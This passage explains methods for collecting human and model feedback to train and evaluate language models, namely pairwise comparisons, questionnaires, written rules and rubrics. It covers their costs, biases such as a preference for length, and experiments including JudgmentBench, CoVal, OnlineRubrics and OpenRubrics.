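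The trained model had become less willing to say "I don't know", and its guesses tended towards the stereotype, which seems to explain much of the rise in bias on BBQ. Judging each answer against a rule didn't stop the overall pattern from getting worse. The stereotype rule didn't necessarily cause the rise, though, because training combined rules with human preferences, and annotators may have preferred definite answers.

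Comparisons and questionnaires also miss this kind of pattern. To find it, a developer has to send the model many matched prompts, such as the ibuprofen question from men and from women, and compare the answers statistically. If the model urged men to see a doctor and merely reassured women, the difference would show up in the totals.

### Whose judgement the data record

Annotators who rank outputs decide for themselves what makes one better than another, so the data reflects their taste, knowledge and prejudices, including some they couldn't put into words. The developer's instructions also have some influence on the rankings. Crowdworkers for HH-RLHF, for instance, had to choose as if they had written the request themselves, so their choices partly record what they imagined a user would want.

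When annotators answer questions about an output, the designer decides what they look at and how much weight each answer gets. If the designer doesn't ask whether the output flatters the user, the annotators' distaste for flattery can enter the data only through an overall rating.

With rules, the designer also decides which outputs are acceptable. An annotator who thinks a rule is foolish still has to enforce it. Glaese and colleagues hope users and affected groups will help write such rules in future. Rules make this possible because people outside the company can read and object to them, which they can't do with the preferences of several hundred anonymous annotators. When a grader applies the rules, its interpretation of them also affects the data.

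Averaging over more annotators can correct for one person's odd taste in a ranking, but not for a designer's oversight in the form or list of rules, because every annotator works from the same one. The table applies this to the ibuprofen question, using the form and the two rules from the first section.

| Possible error | Comparison | Questions | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long answer gains from its length | Not visible in one choice; a length term can correct it across many | The overall rating may rise, but the question on support needn't | Neither rule rewards length |
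| A confident tone hides the false claim about food | Missed unless the annotator knows better | The question directs attention to the claim, but a trusting annotator ticks "all" | The rule directs attention to the claim, but a trusting annotator ticks "meets" |
| The false claim confirms what the user already believes | Missed, and may help the answer to win | Caught only as an unsupported claim | Caught only as an unsupported claim |
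| The answer shown first gains an advantage | Cancelled by randomising the order | Avoided by showing one answer at a time | Avoided by showing one answer at a time |
| Neither answer asks about diuretics | Missed, unless a third answer asks | Missed, unless the overall rating falls | Missed |
| The model gives men and women different advice | Missed | Missed | Missed |

An expert annotator would improve most of the cells in the second row, whatever the method. A pharmacist would also notice the missing question about diuretics, but could record the omission only in an overall rating or in a choice between two answers that differed on that point.

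## What the methods cost in time, money and expertise

A pharmacist would catch more of the faults in the ibuprofen answers than most annotators, but would also charge more per hour. A simple formula for the cost of a dataset is

total cost = F + n × t × w

Here F is the fixed cost of design, n is the number of judgements, t is the time each one takes in hours, and w is the hourly wage. Design includes writing the questions or rules and finding and training the annotators. If an automated grader makes the judgements, the price of running it for each judgement replaces t × w. The count n includes judgements the developer later discards. HelpSteer2's developers discarded about half of their annotations, so each one they kept cost about twice as much.

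### Design and training

Even plain comparisons need some preparation. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues made a video and a detailed instruction document, gave candidates a paid trial of a few hours, and checked their work by hand. They also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to all the annotators to measure agreement. At the project's average of 10 minutes per comparison, this would take each person about 17 hours. Wu and colleagues reviewed about 70 attempts at a five-question test to find 15 workers who could mark errors well.

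Writing rules costs less per prompt when the same rules apply to every prompt. Sparrow needed 23 rules, while HealthBench's physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for individual conversations, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. The paper calls the cost of such work prohibitive.

### When an expensive rubric pays for itself

The figures in this example are invented. A developer wants to test each new version of a medical model on 500 prompts, and pharmacists charge $90 an hour.

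- **Comparisons:** A pharmacist compares the new version's output with the previous version's. This takes four minutes, so each comparison costs $6 and each version costs $3,000. Instructions and training cost $2,000.
- **Rubrics:** A pharmacist spends 20 minutes writing a rubric for each prompt, which costs $15,000 in total. Instructions and training again cost $2,000. For each version, a grader scores the 500 outputs for $50, and a pharmacist spends 10 minutes checking each of 50 scores, for $750.

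| Versions tested | Total with comparisons | Total with rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $17,800 |
| 6 | $20,000 | $21,800 |
| 7 | $23,000 | $22,600 |
| 20 | $62,000 | $33,000 |

The break-even point is the difference in fixed costs divided by the difference in cost per version:

(17,000 − 2,000) / (3,000 − 800) = 6.8

The rubrics are therefore cheaper from the seventh version on. But they never become cheaper if pharmacists have to rewrite a fifth of them for every version, which adds $3,000 each time, or if pharmacists do all the scoring, because 500 scores at 10 minutes each cost $7,500. Reusing rubrics saves money only if they last and a grader can apply them. Comparisons can be reused too, since a reward model trained on them can score later outputs, but its scores become less reliable as the outputs change.

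*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of rubrics being reused. The study tested Hyperscribe, a system that turns recorded medical consultations into updates to the patient's chart. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours on the rubrics, which comes to $91,900 at the study's rate of $100 an hour. A grader then applied the rubrics to seven versions of the system, with 10 outputs for each of 823 cases, or 57,610 outputs in total. The clinicians' work therefore cost about $1.60 per output, which would pay for just under a minute of a clinician's time.

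These rubrics became less useful as the system improved. The median score rose from 84% for the first version to about 95% for the last three, and at least a quarter of the scores for those versions were perfect. At that level, the developer may have to write harder criteria, which moves the break-even point further away. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the work.

### How long a judgement takes

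WebGPT's comparisons took about 10 minutes on average. Nakano and colleagues don't explain why they took this long, but checking sources and claims probably took much of the time. Because most steps were optional in 90% of the tasks, the full procedure probably took much longer than 10 minutes. If the tasks with optional steps took eight minutes on average, for example, the other 10% would have averaged 28.

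At an average of about 10 minutes each, WebGPT's 21,500 comparisons took about 3,600 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. Researching and writing an answer took an annotator about 15 minutes, only five minutes longer than a comparison. Nakano and colleagues saw no straightforward way to break the comparison into much simpler tasks, though they thought the idea worth pursuing. They paid annotators by the hour rather than by the task, so annotators lost no money by reading carefully.

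Wu and colleagues timed two methods with the same workers and questions. Marking the errors in one output and comparing four outputs each took about six minutes. Workers earned an average of $1.65 per question for either task, or $16.50 an hour. At that rate, one pass over the 3,353 questions used to train and test the reward models cost about $5,500 with either method.

Comparing outputs and marking errors took the same time but involved different work. Workers comparing four outputs made six choices, at about a minute each. Workers marking errors dealt with only one output, but they also had to find any missing information in the source passages and write a corrected answer. After the researchers removed ties, the comparisons produced about five usable choices per question. Error marking produced about seven labels on sentences and parts of sentences, plus a judgement of whether the answer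 was complete. It therefore produced at least as many labels for the money, although it covered fewer outputs.

Short outputs are much quicker to judge than long ones. For *Peering Through Preferences*, annotators earned $18 an hour and made 6,000 judgements for about $1,000, or about 17 cents and at most 33 seconds per judgement. The outputs averaged fewer than 50 words, and nobody had to check references. A WebGPT comparison took about 18 times as long, so the length of the text and the amount of checking can matter more than whether annotators compare or rate.

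### How the work grows with outputs and rules

Comparing every pair among n outputs takes n(n − 1)/2 judgements, while scoring each output takes n. Three outputs need three judgements either way. Ten outputs need 45 comparisons but only 10 scores, and 100 outputs need 4,950 comparisons.

*Peering Through Preferences* used GPT-3.5-Turbo to judge five outputs per prompt, so a full set contained 10 comparisons but only five ratings. It asked for every comparison twice, once in each order, to cancel the effect of position. The 46,500 comparisons cost $600, and the 24,600 ratings cost $150.

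Comparisons may take less time than rubric scores for a small group of outputs, because each one can be quicker. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison and 4.73 minutes per rubric score. At those speeds, comparing every pair among six outputs takes 29 minutes and scoring all six takes 28, so comparing every pair is faster only for groups of fewer than six.

Developers seldom need annotators to compare every pair of outputs. Annotators can instead rank the outputs, as InstructGPT's did, or compare each one with a single reference. When a developer adds a new model to 20 existing ones, comparing it with all of them takes 20 judgements per prompt, while scoring it with an existing rubric takes one. The old scores remain usable as long as the rubric and the grader stay the same.

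Verdicts on separate rules multiply too:

verdicts = outputs × rules × annotators per rule

Glaese and colleagues needed about 49,600 verdicts to compare specific rules with a general one (1,078 conversations × 23 rules × 2 annotators). Each annotator judged at most five rules, so covering all 23 once took at least five people, and covering them twice took at least 10 readings of every conversation. Sparrow's classifier could reuse its processing of a conversation, but each new annotator has to read it again. For their ordinary training data, the researchers had annotators judge each conversation on only one or a few rules.

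### The price of expertise

Each rubric that Shah and colleagues accepted took an average of 17.7 minutes of clinicians' time, worth $29.50, including time spent on rubrics that failed. Clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, and a little over half passed the researchers' test. Before writing a rubric, the clinician picked the best and worst of several outputs. The rubric passed only if a grader using it scored the best output above the worst in every combination of three scoring runs. The researchers then used only 1,646 rubrics, two for each case, so clinicians' time cost about $56 per rubric used.

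Half of the clinicians said they became faster with practice, and the other half noticed no change. At 17.7 minutes per rubric, writing one for each of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations would take about 1,500 hours and cost $147,500. Writing HealthBench's actual rubrics probably took longer, because they have nearly 10 criteria per conversation and the clinicians' rubrics typically had five.

Experts can take far longer over harder tasks. *ProfBench* (2025) covers professional work and used annotators with a PhD, an MBA or equivalent experience. They spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, including writing 15 to 60 criteria and applying them to three outputs. At the clinicians' rate of $100 an hour, each task would cost $1,000 to $2,000. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement, so even experts' first drafts need checking by someone else who knows the subject.

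Applying an existing rubric can be expensive. JudgmentBench valued the time of lawyers from large firms at $1,000 an hour and that of other lawyers at $125. The 242 hours of judging came to about $48,500, or roughly $16 per judgement. These rates imply that the large-firm lawyers supplied only about 21 of the hours but over 40% of the value. The total is an estimate of what the time was worth, since many of the lawyers worked for free. It excludes the cost of writing the rubrics, which legal experts had done earlier for another project.

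### The price of a grader's labels

Graders are much cheaper per judgement. The first three rows of the table come from *Peering Through Preferences*, and the rest from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). Jev is a specialised model that returns a choice or a score.

| Judge | Year | Kind of judgement | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 2023 | Rating or comparison of short outputs | $167 |
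| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2023 | Comparison, in both orders | $12.90 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2023 | Rating | $6.10 |
| Gemini | 2026 | Verdict on one criterion | $4.11 |
| DeepSeek | 2026 | Verdict on one criterion | $0.84 |
| Luna | 2026 | Verdict on one criterion | $0.37 |
| Jev | 2026 | Verdict on one criterion | $0.013 |

The last four rows aren't directly comparable with the others, because a rubric score needs several verdicts. With 10 criteria, Gemini would cost about four cents per output. Scoring a million outputs for reinforcement learning would cost about $41,000 with Gemini and $130 with Jev. These differences give developers a strong reason to use a weak grader in training, even though a stronger grader produced a better model in RubricHub's experiments.

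Longer outputs also cost more to grade, because the grader has to process more text for each criterion. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a cost of $130.06 for 5,586 verdicts on long research reports, or 2.3 cents each. The verdicts came from two graders, one of which, Gemini-3-Flash, cost about a sixth as much as the other. Both ranked the three tested systems in the same order, but Gemini-3-Flash gave higher scores. No person settled the disagreements, so nobody knows which grader was more accurate.

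People are still needed to check automatic graders. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI research reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro evaluated 2,304 reports for $629.11, or 27 cents each. To test the graders' reliability, ten annotators with PhD-level training checked 12 reports against 3,695 criteria in total. Two people judged each criterion without seeing the graders' results, and a third resolved their disagreements. Even at one minute per judgement, the first two people's judgements would have taken more than 120 hours altogether. The human check of 12 reports therefore probably cost more than the automatic evaluation of all 2,304.

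A second grading model isn't a good substitute for this check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that the cheap and expensive graders tended to be wrong in the same places.

Language models can also write the criteria cheaply. Shah and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write a rubric for each of their 823 cases for about $14, or two cents per rubric. For the first four versions of Hyperscribe, the rankings from two clinicians' rubrics agreed more closely than those from a clinician's rubric and o3's. For the last three, o3's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' at least as well as the clinicians' agreed with each other, partly because agreement between the clinicians' rubrics had fallen as the outputs improved and became harder to tell apart. The researchers recommend using generated rubrics for routine tests and keeping enough clinician-written ones to check them against.

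### The cost to annotators who handle harmful text

Collecting feedback can also be hard on the annotators. To train Sparrow's classifier on rules against abuse, people had to provoke abusive replies or read conversations that contained them. Glaese and colleagues knew of earlier work in which 62.3% of annotators said that labelling toxic text had affected them more than labelling other text. They therefore ran small pilots first, set strict limits on each harmful subject, and raised a limit only if annotators didn't report being affected.

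Few annotators reported harm, but reports were more common after reading conversations than after probing. One likely reason is that readers saw a conversation before deciding whether to skip it, so skipping couldn't fully protect them. One annotator said that just being offered an upsetting subject could be distressing. Some people who probed Sparrow felt bad about what they had typed, and the researchers changed the instructions to make clear that they didn't take these messages as the annotators' real opinions. Glaese and colleagues suspect that mixing harmful and harmless rules helped keep reported harm low, but they didn't test this.

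These protections left the classifier with very few examples of some faults. Annotators reported about 37 violations of the rule against sexual aggression and about 1,760 of the rule against claiming feelings or opinions.

Developers can reduce the amount of harmful text that people have to write or read. A classifier that takes the rule as input, as Sparrow's did, needs fewer examples. Glaese and colleagues also had a language model write hostile questions for reinforcement learning, so annotators didn't have to write all of them. People still had to label the examples used to train the classifier to recognise violations.

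## Experiments that compare the methods or turn one into another

Cheap judgements are worth collecting only if they are also good, which is hard to check because each method defines quality differently. In a comparison, the better output is the one people choose, while under a rubric it is the one that earns more points. If a pharmacist picks the short ibuprofen answer but the long one scores higher on a rubric, neither result proves the other wrong.

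*JudgmentBench* describes three ways to look for an outside standard for comparing the methods. The first is to measure how well annotators agree, but they may share a bias. The second is to use an external sign of quality, such as a known correct answer, but this often fails in law because a weak brief can win its case on strong facts. The third is to deliberately produce outputs of different quality and see which method detects the difference.

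### Ratings and comparisons of the same outputs

Researchers can also check whether two methods give the same result, which requires no outside standard. For *Peering Through Preferences*, annotators rated outputs from 1 to 7 and separately compared the same outputs in pairs. The researchers then turned the ratings into choices, where the output with the higher rating won and equal ratings made a tie. The table shows the results as percentages of all 500 pairs.

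| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first wins | Comparison: second wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Ratings: first wins | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Ratings: second wins | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The two methods gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people, but its tables show that figure for GPT-3.5-Turbo.) Two unrelated sets of results with the same proportions of ties and wins would differ about 67% of the time.

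Most of the disagreements involve a tie. In the first section's example, the annotator gave both ibuprofen answers a 5 but preferred the long one. That counts as a disagreement, but the two records hardly contradict each other, because a seven-point scale can't show a slight preference. The methods produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

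People also disagree when they all use the same method. The researchers checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others, counting half an agreement when only one side recorded a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time, so differences between people could explain much of the inconsistency. The method would explain more of it if the table combines several annotators' judgements, which should be less noisy than one person's.

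The inconsistent pairs also tended to be closer in quality, where noise has the most effect. The researchers think that annotators judge close pairs by different standards depending on the method. In one case they examined, the annotators who compared two outputs liked the denser one and found the other dull. The annotators who rated the outputs gave the denser one a lower score, partly for not following the instructions.

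### Models that do better on their own kind of test

The same researchers tested whether the choice of method affects the resulting model. They had too little human data to train reward models, so they trained one on 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on 46,500 of its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 outputs from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, for each of 553 new instructions.

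When people compared these outputs with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, outputs picked at random won 33.9% of the time, those picked by the ratings-trained reward model won 39.2%, and those picked by the comparison-trained reward model won 45.1%. When people rated the outputs instead, the ratings-trained model did slightly better, gaining 5 percentage points over random picks, while the comparison-trained model gained 4.3.

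*Peering Through Preferences* concludes that each form of evaluation favours models trained on the same form of feedback, but its results clearly support this only for comparisons. The comparison-trained model led by about six points when people compared responses, while ratings put the two models 0.7 points apart, a gap of about four instructions out of 553 that doesn't clearly favour either. The comparison-trained model was also trained on nearly twice as many judgements, but this doesn't explain why its lead disappeared when people gave ratings. A developer who trains and tests with comparisons should probably repeat the test with ratings before trusting the size of an improvement.

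*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) matched the two kinds of training data more closely by using the same outputs for both. Annotators compared pairs of outputs that had already been rated for HelpSteer2, and recorded the strength of each preference and a written reason for it. Reward models trained on the ratings and on the comparisons did about equally well on RewardBench when each was trained with the best method for its data, which for comparisons meant giving strong preferences more weight. Training first on ratings and then on comparisons gave the best result, 94.1%. Combining preferences with rule judgements had also helped Sparrow (see "Judging outputs against written rules").

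### Fifty-one lawyers and three levels of quality

*JudgmentBench* tests rubrics against comparisons by deliberately producing outputs of different quality. The researchers chose 30 of the 100 tasks in BigLaw Bench, a private collection belonging to Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The chosen tasks include drafting questions for a first client interview and summarising a credit agreement.

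The researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write outputs that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. They produced 50 versions of each task at each level so that one unusually good or bad output couldn't distort the results. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience thought the differences resembled those in junior lawyers' work.

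The quality levels were deliberately hard to tell apart. In a check, GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent output to the good one 69 times out of 100, and the good one to the intermediate one 67 times. Other ways of varying quality raised this figure to as much as 90, but the researchers feared that such easy comparisons would make the method look better than it is.

The 51 lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one output from each level and either scored all three with Harvey's expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed. The methods alternated from task to task, so no lawyer judged the same task both ways. Each method required three judgements per task, and the lawyers made 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons in total.

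| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Judgements that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The second row counts a tie between two rubric scores as half a match. Guessing would give about 0 in the first row and 50% in the second. On both measures, the lawyers recovered the intended order better by comparing outputs than by scoring them, and comparing took well under half the time.

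### Why 0.908 and 66.9% can describe the same judgements

The gap between the methods looks very large in the first row and modest in the second. For the first row, the researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgements on a task before ranking the three levels. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons and averaged the rubric scores. The second row describes single judgements.

Each pair of levels in each task was compared about 17 times. If 17 lawyers each choose correctly 66.9% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 93% of the time. The actual results were close to this. The pooled comparisons ranked the good level above the intermediate one in 93% of tasks, the excellent above the good in 83%, and the excellent above the intermediate in 97%.

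A ranking of only three levels also gives coarse correlations. Without ties, the correlation for a task is 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −0.5 or −1 otherwise. Ordering 24 or 25 of the 30 tasks perfectly and making one such swap in each of the others would give an average of about 0.908.

Pooling helps rubrics much less, because any fault in the shared criteria affects every lawyer's scores. The pooled rubric scores put two levels in the intended order in only 53% to 60% of tasks, depending on which two levels are compared.

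The right measure therefore depends on how many judgements the developer can collect. A benchmark that collects many judgements per task could expect a result similar to the first row. A developer who shows each pair to one annotator gets a result similar to the second, where comparisons have an advantage of 12.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6).

### Reversing which output was longer

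The excellent outputs were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones. Anyone who always chose the longer output would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. The lawyers clearly didn't do that, but length could still have influenced them.

To find out, the researchers brought back 12 annotators to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. Each pair kept its excellent output, but Claude rewrote the weaker one to reverse the difference in length. If the excellent output had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version had about 1,400. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

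The researchers estimated how much of the original advantage was due to length with a simple model:

before = 50 + Q + L

after = 50 + Q − L

L is the effect of being longer and Q is the effect of everything else, both in percentage points. Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 94%.

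The model assumes that being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, and that rewriting the weaker output changed nothing else that mattered. The second assumption is doubtful, because a longer legal memo may discuss more exceptions and risks and therefore be better.

The reversal still makes the main result less certain. In the model, the excellent outputs would win 57% of the re-judged pairs if length had no effect. If length accounted for the same share of the advantage across the whole study, comparisons would match the intended order about 56% of the time, only slightly more than the 54.2% for rubrics. But length may have affected the rubric scores too, and nobody scored the rewritten outputs with a rubric. A fair test would repeat the reversal with both methods.

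Oddly, larger differences in length didn't have a larger effect in the original data. The excellent or better output won 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest gaps in length and 65.7% of those with the largest. The lawyers may have noticed which output was longer but paid little attention to how much longer it was.

### Criteria that couldn't tell the outputs apart

The rubrics were also flawed, because most criteria gave the same result for outputs of different quality. The table compares the points that outputs from two levels received on the same criterion.

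| Levels compared | Better level got more points | Same points | Better level got fewer points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and good | 13.3% | 75.7% | 11.1% |
| Good and intermediate | 13.1% | 75.2% | 11.7% |
| Excellent and intermediate | 14.1% | 75.4% | 10.5% |

About three-quarters of these comparisons were ties, and the rest only slightly favoured the better level. Total scores varied widely, so the ties weren't just a result of outputs earning full marks.

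Harvey's explanations of 84 criteria suggest a reason. About 80% concerned one of the six qualities the researchers had varied, but most of those concerned completeness. A criterion such as "mentions the filing deadline" can't distinguish a shrewd memo from a dull one if both mention the deadline.

The experiment therefore shows only that these rubrics were poor at recovering this difference in quality. The researchers could have written criteria for depth or judgement, although some of these may be hard to put into words. *JudgmentBench* suggests that experienced lawyers recognise qualities, such as strategic judgement, that they can't list in advance. A simpler explanation is that people find it easier to compare two texts than to score one, and the experiment's design can't separate the two explanations.

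All eight language models that the researchers tried as graders showed the same pattern, matching the intended order more often with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, matched it 89.0% of the time with comparisons and 46.5% with rubrics. A grader that strongly favours long outputs would also have done very well at the comparisons, so the high comparison scores aren't necessarily evidence of good judgement.

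Penalties were a major reason GPT-5.4's rubric scores didn't put the outputs in the right order. On average, it awarded intermediate, good and excellent outputs 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points for meeting criteria, which is the right order. But it also deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points for faults, leaving totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. A longer output presumably offers more to find fault with. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 scored the excellent level above the intermediate one in 83% of tasks, up from 37%. Removing the deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

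The intended order is also in some doubt. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience preferred the output that was meant to be better in only 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 74.3% for lawyers with four to seven years' experience. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference may be due to chance. The senior lawyers may also have cared less about whatever Claude changed when its instructions asked for excellent work.

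The researchers didn't train a model on either kind of judgement, so the experiment doesn't show which is better for training. A weak model might still learn to stop inventing cases from a rubric that can't separate two good memos, and it might learn to write longer memos from comparisons that can. The researchers have released the data, so others can fit a reward model to each set of judgements and compare the results on new tasks.

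### A crowd's rankings and its reasons

If comparisons pick up qualities that a rubric's author left out, a developer can try to write those qualities down as criteria. The simplest way is to ask people to explain their choices. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for questions that divide people, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy.

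The data came from OpenAI's collective alignment study, which recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries. The researchers based the artificial prompts on parts of OpenAI's Model Spec that involve value judgements. Each participant saw up to 20 prompts. For each one, they ranked four outputs that a language model had written from different points of view, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). They could also add and rate new criteria.

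Language models removed criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or impossible to apply, which left about 15,000 for 986 prompts. The researchers released them in two forms. CoVal-full keeps all of them, an average of 15.4 per prompt, including ones that contradict each other. CoVal-core has up to four highly rated criteria per prompt. Language models merged and selected these, with human review, so that one output could meet them all.

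In CoVal-full, a criterion that an output meets adds

average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

to its score. A criterion that 16 people rated at 6 on average adds 6 × 2 = 12 points. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated at 9 adds 9, because no one else saw it. Dividing the total by the highest achievable score allows comparisons between prompts. A CoVal-core score is simply the share of criteria that the output meets.

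Choosing compatible criteria involves value judgments. In one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Under two of the prompt's four core criteria, the model should avoid expressing personal opinions and should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would agree with both, but others would say that meeting the second breaks the first. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

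### Predicting rankings of new outputs

Criteria written by people who have just ranked four outputs may fit only those outputs. Hitzig and colleagues therefore ran a second study on 140 of the prompts, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. For each prompt, participants ranked the crowd's original favourite output and two rewrites of it. A language model wrote both rewrites, working up to three of the crowd's criteria into one and making the same number of general improvements to the other without seeing the criteria.

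When two outputs had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. This held for both versions of CoVal and for both groups of participants. Larger differences in score predicted people's choices more reliably, and small ones predicted them barely better than chance.

The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better than they predicted individual rankings. CoVal-full put 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd, and CoVal-core 76%. Averaging many rankings removes much of the disagreement between individuals, which explains both the difference between 60% and 75% and the gap between the two measures in *JudgmentBench*. Four criteria per prompt predicted the combined rankings as well as 15 did, which suggests that many of the extra criteria were redundant or cancelled each other out.

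The criteria did worse on the outputs that people had seen when writing the criteria. On those outputs, the order of the scores matched the crowd's ranking for 61% of pairs with CoVal-full and 58% with CoVal-core. One would normally expect a better fit on the original data than on new data. However, the two sets of outputs differed too much for a direct comparison, and one in three outputs in the second study was a rewrite meant to meet the criteria. The second study's higher figures may therefore depend on that design and might not carry over to the ordinary outputs of other models.

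Even so, the criteria can help a developer interpret a difference between models. GPT-5's "thinking" version met all four criteria for the parent's question, while its chat version missed two because it didn't encourage the parent to express unconditional love or include a short scripted dialogue. A developer who thinks the first is up to the parent can delete that criterion and recalculate the scores. A ranking of the two answers wouldn't have shown that this criterion affected the result. Hitzig and colleagues used the scores to compare models, not to train them.

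### Criteria written during training

Rezaei and colleagues put newly written criteria directly into the reward. As "Systematic errors in each kind of judgement" explains, their method, OnlineRubrics, addresses requirements that a rubric's author didn't foresee. At each training step, it works as follows:

1. The model in training writes eight outputs to a prompt, and an earlier version of the model writes another eight.
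2. OpenAI's o3-mini receives the outputs in pairs, one from each model, together with the existing rubric. It lists the differences that matter and turns those not yet covered into new criteria with weights.
3. A further step merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. A grader, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the outputs on the old and new criteria together, and the training algorithm uses the result as the reward.

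The researchers tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, starting from human-written rubrics. They compared it with using a single overall score from o3-mini and with using new criteria that o3-mini wrote after reading one output at a time. The table gives win percentages for models trained on general prompts.

| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
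|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Overall score from o3-mini | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| The same, with criteria from single outputs | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| The same, with criteria from pairs (original model) | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| The same, with criteria from pairs (previous step) | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The last three rows are the most useful, because they differ only in how o3-mini produced the new criteria. Criteria from pairs of outputs gave better results on all three measures than criteria from single outputs. This supports the idea that comparing outputs helps a language model notice what is good or bad about them, as it may help a person.

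The gains are much smaller after controlling for answer length. Training on human-written rubrics raised the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate by more than 16 points but left the length-controlled rate unchanged. Adding criteria from pairs raised the length-controlled rate by only two to four points. Most of the apparent gain from rubrics seems to have come from longer answers.

Results on the researchers' own test prompts were mixed. On the general prompts, criteria from pairs of outputs gave almost the same rubric scores (62.7 and 63.2 for the two versions of the method) as criteria from single outputs (62.9). On science and maths prompts, one version of the pairwise method had a higher head-to-head win rate than the single-output method, and the other had a slightly lower one.

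In OnlineRubrics, o3-mini rather than a person compares the outputs, so the method doesn't turn human comparisons into rules. The model is instructed to find differences and decide which ones make an answer better, without being given a winner. The new criteria therefore record o3-mini's preferences, even when people wrote the starting rubric.

### Keeping the criteria that reproduce a choice

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from recorded choices instead. A language model receives a prompt and two outputs, labelled as preferred and rejected, and writes criteria that might account for the choice. These include hard rules taken from the prompt, such as a limit of two paragraphs, and broader principles, such as sound reasoning.

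The researchers then showed the model the same two outputs with the new rubric and asked which output fit it better. They kept the rubric only if the answer matched the recorded choice. They used these rubrics to train two models with 8 billion parameters each. One writes a rubric for a new pair of outputs, and the other uses it to choose the better output. Together they form a reward model called Rubric-RM.

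Rubric-RM averaged 68.5 across several tests of reward models, compared with 61.7 for the best competing model of similar size. An untrained model that wrote and applied its own rubrics scored 58.9, so training on the filtered rubrics helped. When Liu and colleagues sampled five verdicts from Rubric-RM and took the majority, its score rose to 71.2.

They also used Rubric-RM to label pairs of outputs for direct preference optimisation, and compared the resulting model with one trained on labels from Skywork, an ordinary reward model that scores outputs without a rubric. Both trained models started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

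| Source of the labels | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 33.5 | 36.2 | 51.3 | 42.8 |
| Skywork | 44.8 | 41.5 | 55.1 | 50.3 |
| Rubric-RM | 38.8 | 50.5 | 56.1 | 56.9 |

The model trained with Skywork won more often on the ordinary AlpacaEval measure, but the one trained with Rubric-RM was nine points ahead after the correction for length. With OnlineRubrics, by contrast, rubrics mostly seemed to encourage longer answers. Hard rules on length may partly explain the difference. In one published example, two rival judges chose the more vivid of two character descriptions, but Rubric-RM rejected it because it exceeded the prompt's length limit.

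The two reward models also differed in their training data and underlying models, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using rubrics instead of comparisons. The main results don't include a judge trained on the same pairs without rubrics, which would show how much the written criteria added beyond the choices themselves. The gains were smaller in medicine. On HealthBench, the model trained with Rubric-RM's labels scored 23.8, compared with 21.6 for the original model and 22.7 for the best alternative.

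### Criteria that explain a choice and criteria that merely fit it

A criterion can favor the same answer as an annotator without being the reason for the annotator's choice. Suppose an annotator chose the long ibuprofen answer. The criterion "explains how the two drugs act" would favor that answer, but so would "has at least four paragraphs" and "reassures the user that the medicine is safe". The filter in *OpenRubrics* could keep any of the three, although the first would encourage useful explanations and the last would encourage false assurances.

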